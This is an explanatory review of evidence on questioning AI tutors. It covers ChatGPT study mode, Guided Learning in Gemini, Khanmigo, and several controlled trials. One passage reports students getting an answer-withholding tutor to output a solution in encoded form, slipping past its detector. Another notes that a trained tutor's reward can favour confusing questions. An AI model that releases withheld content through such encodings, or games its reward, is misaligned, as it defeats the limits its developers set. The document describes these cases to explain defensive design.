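The figures of 0.76 and 0.40 come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them does not show that finer questioning does harm. Direct comparisons, which are fairer, put substep-based software slightly ahead of step-based software, although none of the 11 differences was reliable on its own. VanLehn concluded that the benefit of closer interaction levels off once a tutor responds to each step, and called this the interaction plateau. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* notes one exception in the physics experiments, when novices used material designed for more advanced students.

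The apple problem suggests why the benefit levels off. A student told only that 10% is wrong has to search the whole solution for the mistake, while one told which line is wrong can often find the missing "no" alone. Further questions about that line then mostly lead the student to a correction they could have made without them. Such questions should help more when a single step involves a long chain of unstated reasoning, or when the student lacks the knowledge to correct it.

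VanLehn's group tested this more directly with Andes, a physics tutor that marked each equation a student entered. One version responded to conceptual errors with about a paragraph of explanation, and another covered the same ideas through questions. The questions did better in the first study, but the content of the two versions was not properly matched. Two later studies, with 26 and 12 students, found no reliable difference. In another, with 21 students, the paragraph did better by 0.34 SD, though that could be chance in such a small study. Together, the studies provide no evidence that questions work better than a good paragraph on the same point.

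*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a 2016 meta-analysis of 50 evaluations, found a median gain of 0.66 SD, close to VanLehn's figure for step-based software. Results varied greatly depending on whether researchers used their own tests or standardised ones, so a tutor's apparent benefit depends partly on how closely the test matches what it taught.

### Socratic and didactic tutoring

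The physics experiments compared conversation with text, but VanLehn and colleagues also describe a 2001 study by Rosé, Moore, VanLehn and Allbritton that compared two styles of conversation. One human tutor taught basic electricity to 20 students, using Socratic questioning with some and a didactic style that involved more explanation with the others. The results favored the Socratic students, but the difference was not reliable.

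That study was too small to settle the matter. With ten students in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference was about 1.3 SD or larger. Students in the didactic group also answered questions and joined in discussion, so the study compared more questioning with less. It had only one tutor, so the result may also reflect that person's skill in each style.

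A 2001 study of human tutoring by Chi and others reached a similar result. The researchers trained tutors to prompt students instead of explaining. The students did most of the talking, but learned no more than students whose tutors taught as usual. Craig and colleagues found in 2006 that students could benefit from questions they didn't have to answer. Students learned as much about computers from watching a program's lecture as from conversing with the program. When the researchers added probing questions to the lecture, viewers learned more than the students who had conversed, although the questions may have added content.

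The success of human tutors is also poor evidence for Socratic tutoring, because few of them use it. According to VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, the typical tutor works through problems with the student, gives hints and points out mistakes, but rarely uses questions to lead the student to see that a wrong answer has absurd consequences. VanLehn suggests that when an idea is completely new to a student, explaining it may be better than waiting for the student to work it out, partly because explaining is quicker.

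A tutor can also choose between asking and telling at each step. Cordillera, another physics program from VanLehn's group, first made this choice at random with 64 students. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, a method that finds which choices lead to better outcomes, to derive rules for when to do each. According to VanLehn, the 29 students taught under these rules learned 0.84 standard deviations more than the first group. The groups took part at different stages of the project, so they may have differed in other ways, but the gain is far larger than the average benefit of finer questioning in the 2011 review.

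## ChatGPT study mode: chatbots that hold back the answer

Unlike AutoTutor and Why2-Atlas, a chatbot built on a large language model can discuss almost any homework problem, but it will also solve the problem if a student asks. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), the high-school experiment mentioned earlier, compared a chatbot that gave answers freely with one that held them back. The paper appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025. That year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a mode that guides students instead of giving them the answer.

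### A chatbot that asked to see students' work

About fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and they then took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. The classes differed only in the help students had during practice. Some had just their books and notes. Others also had either GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with longer instructions.

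An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints GPT Tutor's instructions for one problem, finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The instructions included the solution and teachers' notes on likely mistakes, such as giving the slope as 2 instead of 2/3. GPT Tutor had to ask students what they had done so far and where they were stuck, and give no help until they replied. It could then explain a mistake or hint at the next step, but never give the full solution. If a student produced the right answer unaided, it had to ask for an explanation.

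The table shows the results as scores out of 100. The score for each of the two chatbots is the average score of the students who had only books and notes, plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Tutor avoided the harm that GPT Base did, but it didn't improve learning. Its students scored 127% higher in practice than those with only books and notes, but did no better on the exam. The experiment was large enough to make an exam benefit of more than about 2 points (0.08 SD) unlikely. Students with GPT Tutor thought it had helped them do better on the exam, while those with GPT Base didn't notice that they had done worse.

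Students most often asked GPT Base, "What is the answer?" When the researchers repeatedly asked it this, it answered correctly only 51% of the time, so it might have harmed students by teaching them mistakes. Bastani and colleagues think copying did more harm. When GPT Base tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, its users scored lower on that problem but not detectably lower on the matching exam problem, which suggests that they had copied the reasoning without absorbing it.

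Still, unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers, asked for students' work and had the correct solutions, so the experiment can't show how much each difference mattered. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so having the correct solutions would matter less now. Copying would presumably matter at least as much as it did then, since students have less reason to check a more reliable chatbot's answers.

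### What the three products ask

None of the companies cited this experiment when they launched their products, so its influence on them is unclear. But OpenAI raised the same worry, that students might get solutions without making sense of them.

Anthropic launched its learning mode first, in April 2025, as part of a version of its Claude chatbot for universities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) gives "How would you approach this problem?" and "What evidence supports your conclusion?" as sample questions. In August Anthropic opened the mode to all users, who select it from a menu of styles, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude's new 'learning modes' take on ChatGPT's Study Mode*. A related mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaves key pieces of a program for the user to write.

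ChatGPT's study mode followed in July. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the chatbot asks questions to gauge the student's level, then mixes hints, Socratic questions and prompts for self-reflection with short explanations and quizzes. Only some of these are self-explanation prompts. A question about the student's level helps the chatbot adjust its replies, and a quiz may test only recall.

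Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini chatbot in August. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) describes a mix of open-ended questions, step-by-step explanations, diagrams and videos. Meares (2025) used it to learn Spanish and reports in *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* that it explained each concept before checking whether Meares had understood. Explaining first suits beginners better than first asking for their reasoning.

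The companies promise that their chatbots won't give answers straight away, but their announcements give no rule for when a student who is still stuck should get one. Meares makes the firmest promise, writing that Guided Learning will do homework with users but not for them. Even so, it sometimes gives direct solutions, which made up 2.1% of Gemini's messages during a school trial in Sierra Leone, according to *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026).

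In ordinary use, students decide how long the questioning lasts. ChatGPT users can switch study mode on and off mid-conversation, and Claude and Gemini users can choose the ordinary version. This choice makes the modes largely safe from the objection that they are paternalistic, but few students may use them. *Teaching with Gemini* notes that voluntary take-up of new educational tools is often only about 5%.

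### Written instructions

The simplest way to make a chatbot hold back answers is to write system instructions, which the developer adds to every conversation and the user normally doesn't see. GPT Tutor worked this way. OpenAI chose the same method for study mode so that it could revise the instructions quickly in response to student feedback, and accepted that the chatbot would behave inconsistently and make mistakes. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later, but OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) still describes study mode as running on custom instructions.

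Instructions to withhold the answer tend to fail when a student keeps asking for it. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* attributes this to asking too much of a single set of instructions, which has to make the model warm, Socratic, accurate and unwilling to reveal the solution. These aims conflict when a frustrated student demands the answer. For example, the warmest reply to a student who has been stuck for an hour may be to give the solution.

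Google also found that better instructions were not enough, according to Heymans. It therefore trained LearnLM, a family of models for teaching, and built their abilities into Gemini. Guided Learning combines this training with system instructions.

### Training a model to guide

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, show how such training can work. They started with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 797 example dialogues about children's science questions. After the model had learned to imitate the dialogues, they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight replies at a time to the same message, a formula scored them, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely. The formula was:

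reward = α × depth + β × engagement − γ × directness

The researchers chose the weights α, β and γ. Another model rated the child's question and the tutor's reply on a six-level scale of thinking, from remembering a fact to creating something new. Depth is the reply's level minus the question's level, divided by 5. Engagement is a score from 0 to 1 for features such as analogies and open questions. Directness is the share of listed key terms that the tutor reveals before the child has used them.

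If a child asks why plants need sunlight, a reply that uses the key term "photosynthesis" loses points for being too direct. The trained model instead asks the child what would happen to a plant left in the dark for a week.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on 30 new questions, with another language model playing the child. A dialogue counted as a success if the simulated child stated the right concept within four rounds without the tutor ever using a key term. With instructions alone, the small model succeeded in 9 dialogues and revealed a key term in 9. After the full training with the directness penalty switched off (γ = 0), it succeeded in 19 and revealed a key term in 4.

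Surprisingly, the penalty made the results worse, with the model succeeding in only 13 dialogues and revealing a term in 7. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor needed for good hints. The differences could also be due to chance, since there were only 30 questions.

A chatbot can withhold an answer without teaching it. Another model, which relied on instructions and a list of forbidden terms, revealed a term in just 2 dialogues but succeeded in only 12. In most of the others, it withheld the terms, but the simulated child never reached the concept.

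Training can also fail because the reward only approximates good teaching. A rhetorical question is rewarded as engaging even if it confuses the child, and a demanding question is rewarded as deep even if the child can't answer it. A simulated child may not expose these problems, since it never gets bored and leaves. Trained behaviour is also harder to inspect and change than written rules, which is one reason some developers put the rules in a separate program.

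### A separate program that limits help

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* describes such a program, built for two university courses on data structures. The program uses the eight levels of help described earlier. Before each reply, ordinary code sets the highest level allowed, based mainly on the student's record. Students who have mastered less can get more help. The code never reads the student's message, so nothing in the message can raise the limit.

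The language model then writes a reply within that limit. A detector holds back each block of code until it is complete, then removes it if it looks like a solution. In risky cases, a second model compares the draft with the limit, again without seeing the student's message. If the draft reveals too much, the tutor rewrites it once. If the new version still contains solution code, the student gets a standard pointer instead.

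The detector exists partly because students find ways to get answers from a model that is meant to withhold them. In one logged conversation, a student got the model to give the answer in an encoded form that looked like gibberish, so the detector now decodes such text. It still can't catch a solution that the model splits across several blocks, describes in plain prose or writes in another programming language, so the second model is meant to catch these cases. Missing answers in prose would be a far more serious problem in history or literature, where the whole answer is prose.

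A supervisor can also block too much. A student who asks an honest question about a bug and gets only a vague pointer can easily switch to an unrestricted chatbot. The developer therefore also limited this kind of mistake, so that the second model may send back no more than 5% of replies to genuine requests for help for rewriting. The system met this and its other targets, but the tests used scripted students and did not measure learning.

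The program also controls only how much the tutor gives away, so a student can wait for hints without offering any reasoning.

### Trials with students

OpenAI tested study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used slightly different versions of study mode, in sessions of about 40 minutes before each exam. The analysis counted everyone offered study mode, including those who hardly used it. The result is therefore a fair estimate of the effect of offering the tool, but it may understate the benefit to those who use it fully.

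In microeconomics, students offered study mode scored about 15% higher than the others, and both versions of study mode did better than ordinary resources. The 15% is a relative figure, so if the comparison group had averaged 60 points, the study-mode groups would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience, the difference also favoured study mode but was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems reduced some students' study time. OpenAI says the results are early and that one exam can't show whether gains last.

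*Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* reports a smaller trial of study mode in science lessons, with 90 tenth-graders split into three groups. One was a control group, one was taught through argument-driven inquiry, in which students build and defend arguments from evidence, and one had the same kind of lessons with study mode added. The study-mode group improved more than both other groups in scientific argumentation and critical thinking, and reported more confidence and engagement. It did not improve detectably more in planning and monitoring its own learning, the habit that self-questioning might be expected to build.

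Because two of the groups had inquiry lessons, the trial can separate the effect of adding study mode from the effect of the teaching method. But if the groups were equal in size, each had only about 30 students, so the trial could reliably detect only large differences. Small trials that find an effect also tend to overestimate it.

Google ran a much larger trial with Fab AI, an education organisation, involving 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the other half had normal lessons. In a typical Guided Learning lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked on it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Students couldn't switch to ordinary Gemini because the researchers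 had restricted their accounts.

The Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 SD higher on the final test after adjustment for earlier scores, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to large. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) also describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That sounds more dramatic because the conversion assumes students in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year.

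Some of the gain may come from students spending more time on mathematics overall. The timetable included about three hours of mathematics a week, half of it meant for Guided Learning, but several classes used Gemini for several hours a week more than requested.

The benefit also varied widely. Students who started one standard deviation (SD) above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while those who started one below gained only about 0.05. Grade 8 students gained about 0.35 SD, but grade 7 students did 0.08 SD worse with Guided Learning than without it. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so that loss may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the younger students benefited. Ghahramani acknowledges that stronger students gained more but doesn't mention the grade 7 result.

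Weaker and younger students may have known too little to use the questions, like the children in earlier studies who couldn't yet explain what they were learning. The researchers suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers also matter. Reading is the least convincing explanation, since weaker readers gained about as much as stronger ones.

About 76% of Gemini's messages in the trial contained guiding questions. Over the weeks, the share of conversation devoted to getting solutions fell from 25% to 6%, which suggests students adapted to a chatbot that seldom gave solutions. But students shared devices, so the researchers couldn't link conversations to test scores or tell whether students who answered more questions also learned more.

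### Why a control group without AI is not enough

In all three trials, a group with a questioning chatbot did better on at least one test than a group without one. This can't show that the questioning caused the gain, because students with study mode or Guided Learning also got explanations, examples and immediate feedback, and those in Sierra Leone got a new kind of lesson too. To isolate the questioning, researchers would have to give both groups the same model and have it question one group while explaining directly to the other. Other researchers have run tests of this kind, but none of these three trials included that comparison.

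An ordinary chatbot can produce a similar gain without questioning students or withholding answers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, either with off-the-shelf AI or without it. The students with AI scored 0.25 SD higher on tests they took unaided, and the gain persisted a week later. The gain in Sierra Leone was almost exactly the same size, but the students and tests were too different for the match to mean much.

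This also complicates the Turkish result, in which an ordinary chatbot did harm. The tasks may explain the difference. The Turkish students had practice problems with definite answers, which they could copy without learning the method. The undergraduates had to learn about a topic, and AI let them spend less time writing and more time looking for information. If so, withholding answers matters most when students are tempted to copy them.

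Whether GPT Tutor appears to help also depends on the control group. Students who used it scored about 5 points (0.18 SD) higher on the exam than those who used GPT Base, but no higher than those who had only books and notes. Switching to something like GPT Tutor might therefore help students who already use ordinary chatbots, but this evidence gives schools no reason to introduce it where students practise without AI.

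## Khanmigo in Tennessee: what students do when the tutor only asks

In the Sierra Leone trial, teachers built whole lessons around a guiding chatbot. Many schools instead offer one alongside ordinary practice software, and students can ignore it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied this arrangement for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

The students were behind in math and attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions using Khan Academy, a nonprofit's website of lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial work. Counting each school's grades separately, the study had 53 grades, 28 with Khan Academy and 25 without.

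Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023 and set it up to give hints and ask questions without stating answers. For most of the trial, students opened it by clicking an icon beside the exercise. They could type a message or click a suggested one, such as a request for help one question at a time. Some of Khanmigo's questions were self-explanation prompts, such as asking how a student had got an answer. Others directed attention to part of the problem, for example by asking what the student noticed about the points on a number line.

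### Gains that practice alone could explain

Students assigned to Khan Academy practised on it for about 30 minutes a week. Their scores rose by about 0.06 SD more per school year than those of the comparison group. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and about 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more, although the difference between the years could be due to chance. A gain of 0.08 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The evidence for any gain is fairly weak, since the overall result narrowly passes or narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, depending on the method.

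These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions (about 40% by spring 2026), often because they had caught up. The researchers kept counting them because dropping them would have left the Khan Academy group with too many of the students who had benefited least. To estimate the effect of a full year of participation, they divided the second-year gain by the share of the time that students had spent in the program, about 61%, and got about 0.14 SD. This calculation assumes that students stop benefiting as soon as they leave, so 0.14 is too high if some of the benefit lasts.

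Khan Academy without an AI tutor produces similar gains. Oreopoulos and Low compare their results with an earlier study by Taryn Eames and colleagues, which used the same test. In that study, each hour of practice without Khanmigo raised scores by an average of 0.0047 SD, and by 0.0086 SD in classrooms where students turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The Tennessee students practised for about 10.8 hours before their second-year tests. At those rates, practice alone would raise their scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD, and the actual gain was 0.084 SD.

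The tutor may still have helped. The Tennessee students gained more per hour than the average in the earlier study, even though weaker students usually gained less in that study. Khanmigo could explain part of the difference, but so could close supervision or chance.

Every student assigned to Khan Academy also got Khanmigo, so the trial cannot separate the tutor's effect from the platform's. Separating them would require a third group that used Khan Academy with the tutor turned off. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, concludes that the tutor added nothing, but the trial cannot show this.

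Comparisons among the students who had Khanmigo don't settle the question either. Students who mastered more skills per week made larger gains. After the researchers accounted for skills mastered, students who chatted more did not make larger gains. But if chatting helped students master skills, this adjustment would attribute that benefit to mastery instead of the tutor.

The whole package cost schools only about $15 per student per year, because the sessions and their teachers were already in place.

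### How often students wrote to the tutor

The researchers had detailed message records for 563 students in the second year. They divided each student's work into exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Over half of the roughly 100,000 sessions contained a mistake. 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, but most used it little. The table gives figures for the median student, counting clicks on suggested messages.

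| Occasion | Share in which the student messaged Khanmigo |
|---|---|
| Days of practice | 33% |
| All exercise sessions | 14% |
| Exercise sessions with a mistake | 17% |

The median student made a mistake in 79 sessions during the year, so 17% is about 13 conversations. Students sent only slightly more messages in sessions with a mistake (an average of 1.1) than in sessions without one (0.8).

A tenth of students used the tutor much more, messaging it in at least half of the sessions where they made a mistake. When students wrote during such a session, they typically sent three messages, but a few long conversations raised the average to 6.5.

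In the other 83% of sessions with mistakes, students may have dealt with their mistakes without Khanmigo. They could have corrected a slip themselves or asked the teacher, who had only a few other students to look after. The message records don't capture the teacher's help. Even so, these students needed extra help in mathematics, and most seldom asked Khanmigo for it.

### Bare answers and stated reasons

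Oreopoulos and Low also classified every message that students sent during exercises. Fixed rules identified clicks and plain numbers, and a language model sorted the rest. The researchers paraphrased the examples in the table to protect students' privacy.

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% | "10, 6" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
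| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Low effort, including requests for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

Students asked a mathematical question or gave a step of reasoning in about one in seven messages, which is roughly one such message for every two days a student practised.

In one exchange that did contain reasoning, a student asked whether the answer was 60. Khanmigo confirmed that it was 60 degrees and asked how the student had worked it out. The student replied that the angle was less than 90 and all the other options were bigger, so it had to be 60. This reasoning is sound, but it works only when there are options to eliminate. The correct answer alone would not have shown that the student reached it by elimination.

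Oreopoulos and Low give two possible explanations for the bare answers but can't tell from their data which is right. Students may have been making as little effort as possible, or they may have been answering as asked, since a question about the side lengths of a rectangle only calls for two numbers.

Another exchange makes the second reading more plausible. A student finding the area of a triangle entered 48, and Khanmigo asked how they got it. The student typed "6 x 8", which the researchers counted as a bare answer. But it gives the student's whole method and shows the mistake, which was finding the area of a rectangle without halving it. Khanmigo identified the problem and asked what to do next for a triangle.

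The 14.5% figure therefore probably understates how often students revealed their reasoning, and it depends as much on the tutor's questions as on the students. In the geometry tutor, students gave reasons just by naming a theorem, and they still did better on unfamiliar problems. A short reply can reflect thought if the question requires it, but a student could answer "10, 6" by reading two labels off a diagram.

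### Why students left the tutor alone

Students may have given up on Khanmigo because they wanted answers and got questions instead. Barshay writes that they largely stopped using it after it refused to give answers, but the published results don't show whether the refusals came first. Among students still in the remedial program, use held steady at about 2.6 chats a week between fall 2025 and spring 2026, even as weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes. If refusals were steadily driving students away, chats should have fallen, though some students may have given up earlier.

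Some students were frustrated. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo when it first came out, said students disliked it because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give away the answer, according to the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. One Tennessee student told Khanmigo to just give the answer, saying the problem was already marked wrong and there was no point in redoing it.

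Students also neglect AI tutors in other subjects, so irritation with a maths tutor's questions can't be the whole explanation. *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them* reports that Stanford researchers followed about 350 elementary-school students whose districts had set aside time for an AI reading tutor. The students were supposed to log on for at least two half-hour sessions a week but used the tutor very little. Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research center at Stanford, says in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that very low take-up is researchers' biggest finding about AI tutoring.

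Oreopoulos and Low put more weight on help avoidance. Asking for help takes effort now, while the benefit is uncertain and comes later. Struggling students are the least likely to ask unprompted. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, compares Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over. He says some students will, but most won't.

A change during the trial supports this explanation. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after an exercise page loaded, so students no longer had to click to reach the tutor. The researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it, including in sessions with a mistake. The click was evidently not much of an obstacle, and students still had to decide they wanted help and write to the tutor to get it.

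Many students may not have known what to say. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told Chalkbeat that students "aren't great at asking questions well". She told Education Week (2025) that she had found printed cards on students' desks that taught them how to interact with the AI. Musall thought Khanmigo did little for students who hadn't engaged with the material enough to know what they were looking for.

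Students clicked on the suggested messages, which let them start a conversation without composing a question, but they still used the tutor little. Khanmigo responds with a question of its own, and a student who doesn't know what to ask may not know how to answer it. When Khanmigo asked one student about the hour hands on some clocks, the student typed "idk". Khanmigo then asked what number the short hand was pointing to, and the student asked for the answer.

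*Want Students to Think With AI?* (Kentz, 2026) blames a lack of stakes and argues that teachers should assess the conversation itself. The explanation is plausible, since nothing in the trial rewarded a thoughtful reply. But only 9.3% of messages in the records were off-task, so Kentz's claim that students' conversations were rarely about mathematics is a poor description.

Help avoidance and not knowing what to say fit the evidence better than frustration alone, and each can make the other worse. A student who avoids asking for help may respond if the tutor speaks first, but one who does not know enough to reply needs some teaching.

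Goblins, a maths practice website, has an AI tutor that can talk with students through a cartoon avatar of their teacher. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that half of 6,000 middle-school students in an Arizona district used it to solve at least two teacher-assigned problems a week. This figure counts problems solved, not messages to the tutor. The Tennessee students also did well on practice, averaging about half an hour a week, which only 6% of the Goblins students reached. Both cases show that schools can get students to practise with software, but the Goblins figures don't show that students will choose to discuss their reasoning with it.

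### Khan Academy's response and redesign

Khan acknowledged the low use before the trial was published, calling Khanmigo "a non-event" for many students in April 2026. That spring, Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reported that only about 15% of students with access engaged with it. The Tennessee figure was 96%, but it counts every student who sent at least one message, and those students had daily sessions set aside for the platform.

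In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, written after the trial appeared in August, Khan called 0.14 SD the result that mattered most. He pointed out that 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software in their comparison classes, so the trial mostly compared Khan Academy with competing products. This makes the small gain more impressive. But Khan also describes 0.14 as the gain among students who stayed in the program all year. It is an estimate scaled up from the result for all students, and it may be too high for the reason given earlier.

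Khan accepts that students rarely used the tutor. He blames their reluctance to seek help, and says that having to open the tutor themselves made it worse. Khan Academy had already begun to change this design. THE Journal's *Khan Academy Revamps Platform for School Districts* (2025) describes a pilot of a version with Khanmigo built into the learning platform. That version reached Khan Academy's American teachers in late June 2026, after the trial had ended.

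According to Barshay's report on Khanmigo, the redesigned tutor gives students who ask for help before trying a problem little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer, it opens automatically and offers to work through the problem, so students no longer have to recognise that they need help or think of a question. Khan writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the tutor also prompts students to explain how they reached an answer. They can still decline to answer, and schools can turn the tutor off.

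This goes further than the change in January, which opened a chat window whether or not the student needed help. A question about a specific mistake gives the student something definite to respond to. But a student who doesn't want to talk can ignore the question as easily as the chat window.

Khan also plans to let students who get a problem wrong redo it with Khanmigo's help and have it count towards the correct answers they need. This would give the Tennessee student who saw no point in redoing a problem a reason to try. But students who only want the credit could also give more answers without explaining them, unless the tutor checks that they have understood.

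The results published since then give little evidence of whether the redesign gets more students to respond. From October 2025 to April 2026, Khan Academy compared versions of Khanmigo in about 20 product tests, covering more than 15 million conversations. Its main measure of learning was whether students who had used the tutor got the next problem on the same skill right without help. Telling Khanmigo which recent problems a student had got right or wrong raised this measure by 3.4%. Having Khanmigo offer a review of earlier skills that the student hadn't mastered raised it by 2.7%.

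The second change is sensible for students who know too little to answer a tutor's questions. But the gains are small, and Khan Academy overstates the measure by calling it learning "transfer". *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) specifies that the next problem comes from the same exercise in the same sitting, so a student could get it right by repeating a method learned minutes before. The measure also leaves out students who never use the tutor, who were the main problem in Tennessee.

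Khan Academy also used an automatic rating to track whether students were reasoning in their conversations or just receiving information. Giving Khanmigo a readable record of the student's conversations about the same skill over the previous 24 hours improved this rating by about 5%. In August 2026, Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* reported early signs that diagrams students can manipulate also increase engagement, but gave no figures. A student who drags a line on a graph shows the tutor something about their thinking without putting it into words, which may suit students who would otherwise type "idk".

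*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, provides better evidence on whether a tutor should start the conversation. It reports a separate experiment in the same Tennessee district on tutoring that began automatically after students made mistakes.

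## The fence-equation experiment: questions after every mistake

Students in the Khanmigo trial rarely asked for help after a mistake, so a tutor may do more good by starting the conversation itself. Two experiments besides the second Tennessee one have tested this. The one in *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) compares questions with explanations more directly.

The researchers recruited American adults online and asked each to write an equation for a problem in which a farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure beside a river, and the river side needs no fence. The 470 people who got this right received $1 each and left. Of those who got it wrong, 400 completed the study and received $4 each.

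These 400 people practised on three new kinds of fence: one with a gate, one with internal dividers, and one whose sides cost different amounts per foot. The groups differed only in what they got after each attempt. One group saw the correct equation. Another also got a general explanation of why it was right, with a labelled diagram. A third group got the same explanation and, if they were wrong, two or three sentences about their own mistake, written by the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the Socratic group, people who were wrong chatted with the same model, which asked questions to lead them to the answer.

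### From the wrong equation to the right one

In the gate problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides x and y. One of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate, which needs no fencing. One participant in the Socratic group entered x + 2y = 500, which leaves out a whole side.

The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant correctly gave 2x + 2y. It then asked how a 10-foot gate would change the amount of fencing. The participant replied that the side with the gate wasn't needed and went back to x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or just 10 feet of it, and how to write that side's length with only the gate subtracted. The participant saw the mistake and entered the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

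The turning point was the participant's remark that the side wasn't needed. The equation alone could have been a slip, but this reason showed that the participant thought the gate filled the whole side. Self-explanation prompts are meant to draw out such reasons, but the tutor hadn't asked for one. It had asked for the next piece of the equation, and its last question gave away most of the step. Once someone had the right equation, the tutor had instructions to explain briefly why it was right and ask nothing more. The tutor therefore mostly drew out revised attempts and did much of the explaining itself.

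The tutor also had a fixed rule for when to give the answer. An ordinary program checked each equation, and if none was right after six replies, it prompted the model to state and explain the answer. The companies' announcements of their study modes don't describe such a rule.

### A result the researchers did not expect

Before collecting data, Asher and colleagues registered their predictions that the Socratic tutor would take much longer than the explanations, make practice feel more burdensome, and teach no more. The tutor did take much longer, but it taught more and did not make practice feel more burdensome.

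Participants took a test straight after the session. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as a fence with two gates. One, like the river problem, had a missing side, which the practice had not covered. The last combined several features. The table shows average scores, practice time, and how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from 1 to 6, that the session was frustrating.

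| Feedback after each attempt | Practised skills | Missing side | Combined problem | Minutes of practice | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Socratic tutoring | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 | 2.5 |

With the tutor's help, people in the Socratic group corrected 131 of their 206 mistakes, or 64%. The other groups could not retry problems, so there is no comparable figure for them. On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 9 points higher than the two explanation groups combined. This difference of 0.24 standard deviations would move an average person to about the 59th percentile.

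The evidence for this gain is weak. Its p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it was one of three test results the researchers compared. The Socratic group scored only 6 points higher than the group given the general explanation alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is more credible because the researchers had predicted the opposite and so had little reason to tilt the analysis towards a benefit.

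The Socratic tutor had no detectable advantage on the other two kinds of problem. All four groups did far better on the missing-side problem than on the river problem at the start, when the average score was 15%. Selection probably explains part of that rise, because the study admitted only people who had just failed such a problem, and some of them would have done better on a second try anyway.

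Personalised explanations, in which a language model described the person's exact mistake, were not detectably better than general ones, and neither kind reliably beat simply showing the correct equation. One possible reason is that people who got a personalised explanation also got the general one, so they had more to read, some of it redundant.

### Questions, retries or extra time

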